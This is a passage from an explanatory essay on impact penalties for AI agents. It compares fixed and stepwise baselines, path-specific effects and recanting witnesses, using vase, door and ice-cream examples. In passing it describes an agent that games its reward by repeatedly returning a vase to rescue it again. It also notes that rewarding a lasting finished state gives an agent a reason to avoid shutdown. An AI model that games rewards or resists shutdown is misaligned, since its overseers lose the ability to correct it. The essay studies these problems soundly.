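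For an agent, the estimand would compare its behavior with a slightly weaker version of it. A car's logs contain many bends taken at 50 kilometers an hour and many taken at 45, but probably none taken with nobody steering. The designer could therefore learn the effect of driving 10% slower from ordinary logs.

The comparison measures only what a small change would achieve. Suppose a delivery robot knocks a vase off a shelf whenever it passes faster than 1 meter per second. If it passes at 2 meters per second, slowing by 10% doesn't save the vase, so the measured effect is 0. If it passes at 1.05 meters per second, slowing by 10% saves the vase, so the effect is 1. A penalty based on this estimand would push the robot away from the threshold in both directions.

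When actions are repeated, the robot's response to one intervention can offset the next. *Modified treatment policies that depend on the sequence of natural treatment values* (2026) defines the *natural value* of a treatment as the one that would have occurred if the intervention had stopped just before it. If the robot falls behind schedule after its first slow stretch, its natural speed for the next one may be 2.2 meters per second instead of 2. Cutting that by 10% gives 1.98, so the robot's policy has undone nearly all of the change.

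### Protecting what follows from the goal

Changing the reference policy doesn't show which effects belong to the task. Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal diagram to identify them. When a task has a goal state, they treat the variables which that state affects, called its *children*, as the task's consequences. The agent should leave these alone but may undo its other effects. For example, a robot may close the front door behind it but should not put a rescued vase back on the belt.

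In a causal diagram, "children" strictly means direct effects, but the proposal should presumably cover later ones too, such as the flowers that someone puts in the rescued vase. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the proposal to tasks with no goal state. The proposal also protects unwanted consequences, such as the wilting plants in the heated house or the pollution from a nuclear power plant that an agent has built (an example Krakovna discussed in the AXRP interview).

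A different test classifies effects by whether the agent intended them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to its utility. This can identify the means an agent uses, but it doesn't separate the damage of a vase broken in passing from the benefit of flowers placed in a rescued vase, because both lie off that path.

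### Effects along some paths only

Both the goal and the way the agent reaches it can affect the same variable, so protecting whole variables is too crude. A *path-specific effect* counts only the influence that travels along chosen arrows in the diagram. Nabi and colleagues use path-specific effects to separate a drug's chemical effect from its effect on whether patients keep taking it. They compare outcomes while holding adherence at the level it would have had under a reference drug.

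In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) apply the idea to what they call *delicate* parts of the world, which an agent shouldn't use as a means. In their example, a person blocks the short way to an ice cream. The agent gets a reward of 1 for taking the long way, or 10 for pushing the person into the river and taking the short way. Their method calculates rewards as though the person stayed on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way.

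This removes a reason to interfere with the person, but it doesn't penalize harming them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues saw both effects in a simulated recommender system whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. The preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random.

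An impact penalty could use path-specific effects the other way round, by penalizing only effects that don't pass through the goal. Let G be 1 if the agent completes its task, and let Y(a, g) be the number of broken vases after actions a if G is set to g. The total effect splits into two parts:

Y(a, G(a)) − Y(0, G(0)) = [Y(a, G(a)) − Y(0, G(a))] + [Y(0, G(a)) − Y(0, G(0))]

The first bracket is the side effect, and the second is the consequence of completing the task. If the robot takes a vase off the belt and keeps it safe, the side effect is 0 − 0 = 0. If it then puts the vase back, the side effect is 1. Leaving the front door open on the way to the shop also gives 1, and closing it gives 0. The penalty handles both cases, but it requires some strange counterfactuals. To calculate Y(0, 1) for the shopping trip, the designer has to imagine a robot that is at the shop without having left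 the house.

### A variable on both kinds of path

The split becomes harder to learn when an early action changes something that affects both the goal and the side effect. Suppose a robot opens a window to dry a painted shelf, and the paint dries only if there is a draft. Once the shelf is dry, its owner puts a vase on it, and the draft knocks the vase off. The draft contributes to the damage directly, by knocking the vase off, and through the completed task, by drying the shelf.

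Isolating the direct route means asking whether the vase would have broken if the shelf had dried as it did but the draft had been what it would be with the window shut. Suppose there is a draft on 60% of days with the window open and 40% with it shut. The vase then breaks on 60% of days with the window open. The side effect is 60% minus the share of days that would have a draft either way, and no experiment can measure that share.

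| How drafts with the window open and shut are related | Drafty either way | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the window never stops a draft | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| The two are independent | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Every day has a draft in exactly one case | 0 | 0.60 |

Statisticians call the draft a *recanting witness*, because the calculation first gives it one value and then takes that back for the other path. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) cites a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl for diagrams without hidden variables. Under a standard structural model, a path-specific effect can be learned from data if and only if there is no recanting witness. (Farquhar and colleagues state the condition the wrong way round, apparently by mistake.)

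Agents that act repeatedly will face this problem all the time. Farquhar and colleagues note that the state after the first action usually affects both the delicate and the ordinary parts of the world later, so the problem is absent only for one-step effects. This is the treatment-confounder feedback that the g-formula was designed to handle. The g-formula still gives the total effect, which is 0.2 in the shelf example, but not how much of it comes through each of the two paths.

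The effect can still be divided in some ways. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers four routes from treatment to outcome and finds that only the two passing through the witness can't be separated, so a designer could still estimate those two together. Nabi and colleagues avoid the problem by giving separate values to the arrows that leave the treatment. Smoking, for example, exposes people to both nicotine and smoke, and a nicotine patch delivers nicotine without the smoke. With a simulator, a designer can calculate the effect along every path by assuming how the witness's values are related, but the results depend on that assumption.

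### Rewarding the finished state or resetting the baseline

Krakovna and colleagues' main proposal is still to use the fixed inaction baseline and to reward the agent for as long as the task stays done. They argue that a reward function can't be expected to list all side effects but should specify what completing the task means.

In the AXRP interview, Krakovna gave an example of a poorly designed reward. In her first version of the vase environment, the agent earned a reward each time it took the vase off the belt, so it kept putting the vase back and rescuing it again. She changed the layout so that the agent couldn't catch up with the vase a second time, but she thought the underlying problem was the reward.

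The three drawbacks that Lindner and colleagues see in this proposal vary in strength:

- **A large reward may drown out the penalty.** If keeping a rescued vase safe earns 3β per step, the agent will also accept further harm of up to 2 per step when it can't finish the task without causing it. But if it can avoid that harm at little cost, the penalty still gives it a reason to do so.
- **Some tasks have no finished state.** The proposal has no answer for an agent that drives a taxi or trades shares all day.
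- **The agent has a reason to avoid shutdown.** A designer could reduce this incentive by paying the agent at shutdown for the time that the task is expected to stay done.

Krakovna gave the interview after Lindner and colleagues published their objections, but she didn't address them one by one. She accepted that her approach requires more work on the reward, and that specifying all the good consequences of a task is difficult. For example, a cure for cancer changes the lives of everyone it saves, so under an absolute penalty, the reward for the cure would have to outweigh a deviation that grows with each survivor.

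She also suggested resetting the baseline whenever the agent completes a task or part of one. In the 20-step vase example, the baseline would restart with the vase already off the belt. Keeping it safe would then give no penalty, while putting it back would give a penalty of 15β, because the vase would be broken from time 6 to time 20.

A reset can also hide delayed harm. If the robot reaches the shop before the wind knocks over the vase at home, the new baseline already includes the open door, so the penalty misses the broken vase. The designer can catch this by comparing inaction rollouts from the old and new baselines at each reset. Frequent rewards are also a problem, because resetting at every step turns the fixed baseline into a stepwise one. Krakovna called the idea "a bit hacky".

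### Which baseline to prefer

The next table applies the proposals to the rescued vase, the front door and a robot that heats a house until the plants begin to wilt. It assumes absolute differences and suitable weights.

| Proposal | Keeps the vase off the belt | Closes the door | Waters the plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline, one-time reward | no | yes | no, turns the heat off |
| Stepwise baseline with full rollouts | yes | no | no |
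| Fixed baseline, reward while the task stays done | yes | yes | yes |
| Fixed baseline, reset at each reward, with rollouts | yes | yes | no |
| Fixed baseline, protecting what follows from the goal | yes | yes | no |

The case for the stepwise baseline is strongest for agents that run for a long time. Turner and colleagues treat reward design as a process in which designers repeatedly watch the agent, find mistakes and correct the reward. The important question is then whether the agent's next action, starting from the current state of the world, makes later correction harder. Krakovna conceded in the interview that the world in which a long-running agent never acted becomes less and less relevant. After five years, people will have built their lives around what the agent did, and returning to the world where it never acted could do great damage.

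The argument for the fixed baseline is that an agent should remain responsible for harm it has set in motion. Under a stepwise penalty with truncated or absolute differences, an agent that has opened a door or accelerated toward a red light gains nothing by preventing the resulting accident. A designer could add a reward for each repair, but would then have to list the side effects in advance, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

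Lindner and colleagues reject both baselines as they stand. Each baseline either discourages all offsetting or allows all of it, and neither is safe when the agent must keep control of something that moves. By 2021, Krakovna had come closer to this view. She still preferred some version of the fixed baseline, but she found all the existing options unsatisfying and thought there might be no elegant answer.

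For a short task with a clear finished state, the fixed baseline with a continuing reward seems the best of these options. Fetching shopping has few intended consequences and many possible side effects, so it is easier to reward the finished task than to list the repairs. For an agent that invents medicines or runs a household for years, the intended consequences are too numerous to list, and the fixed baseline loses most of its advantage. In either case, if the agent is steering a car, the reference policy should also steer it.
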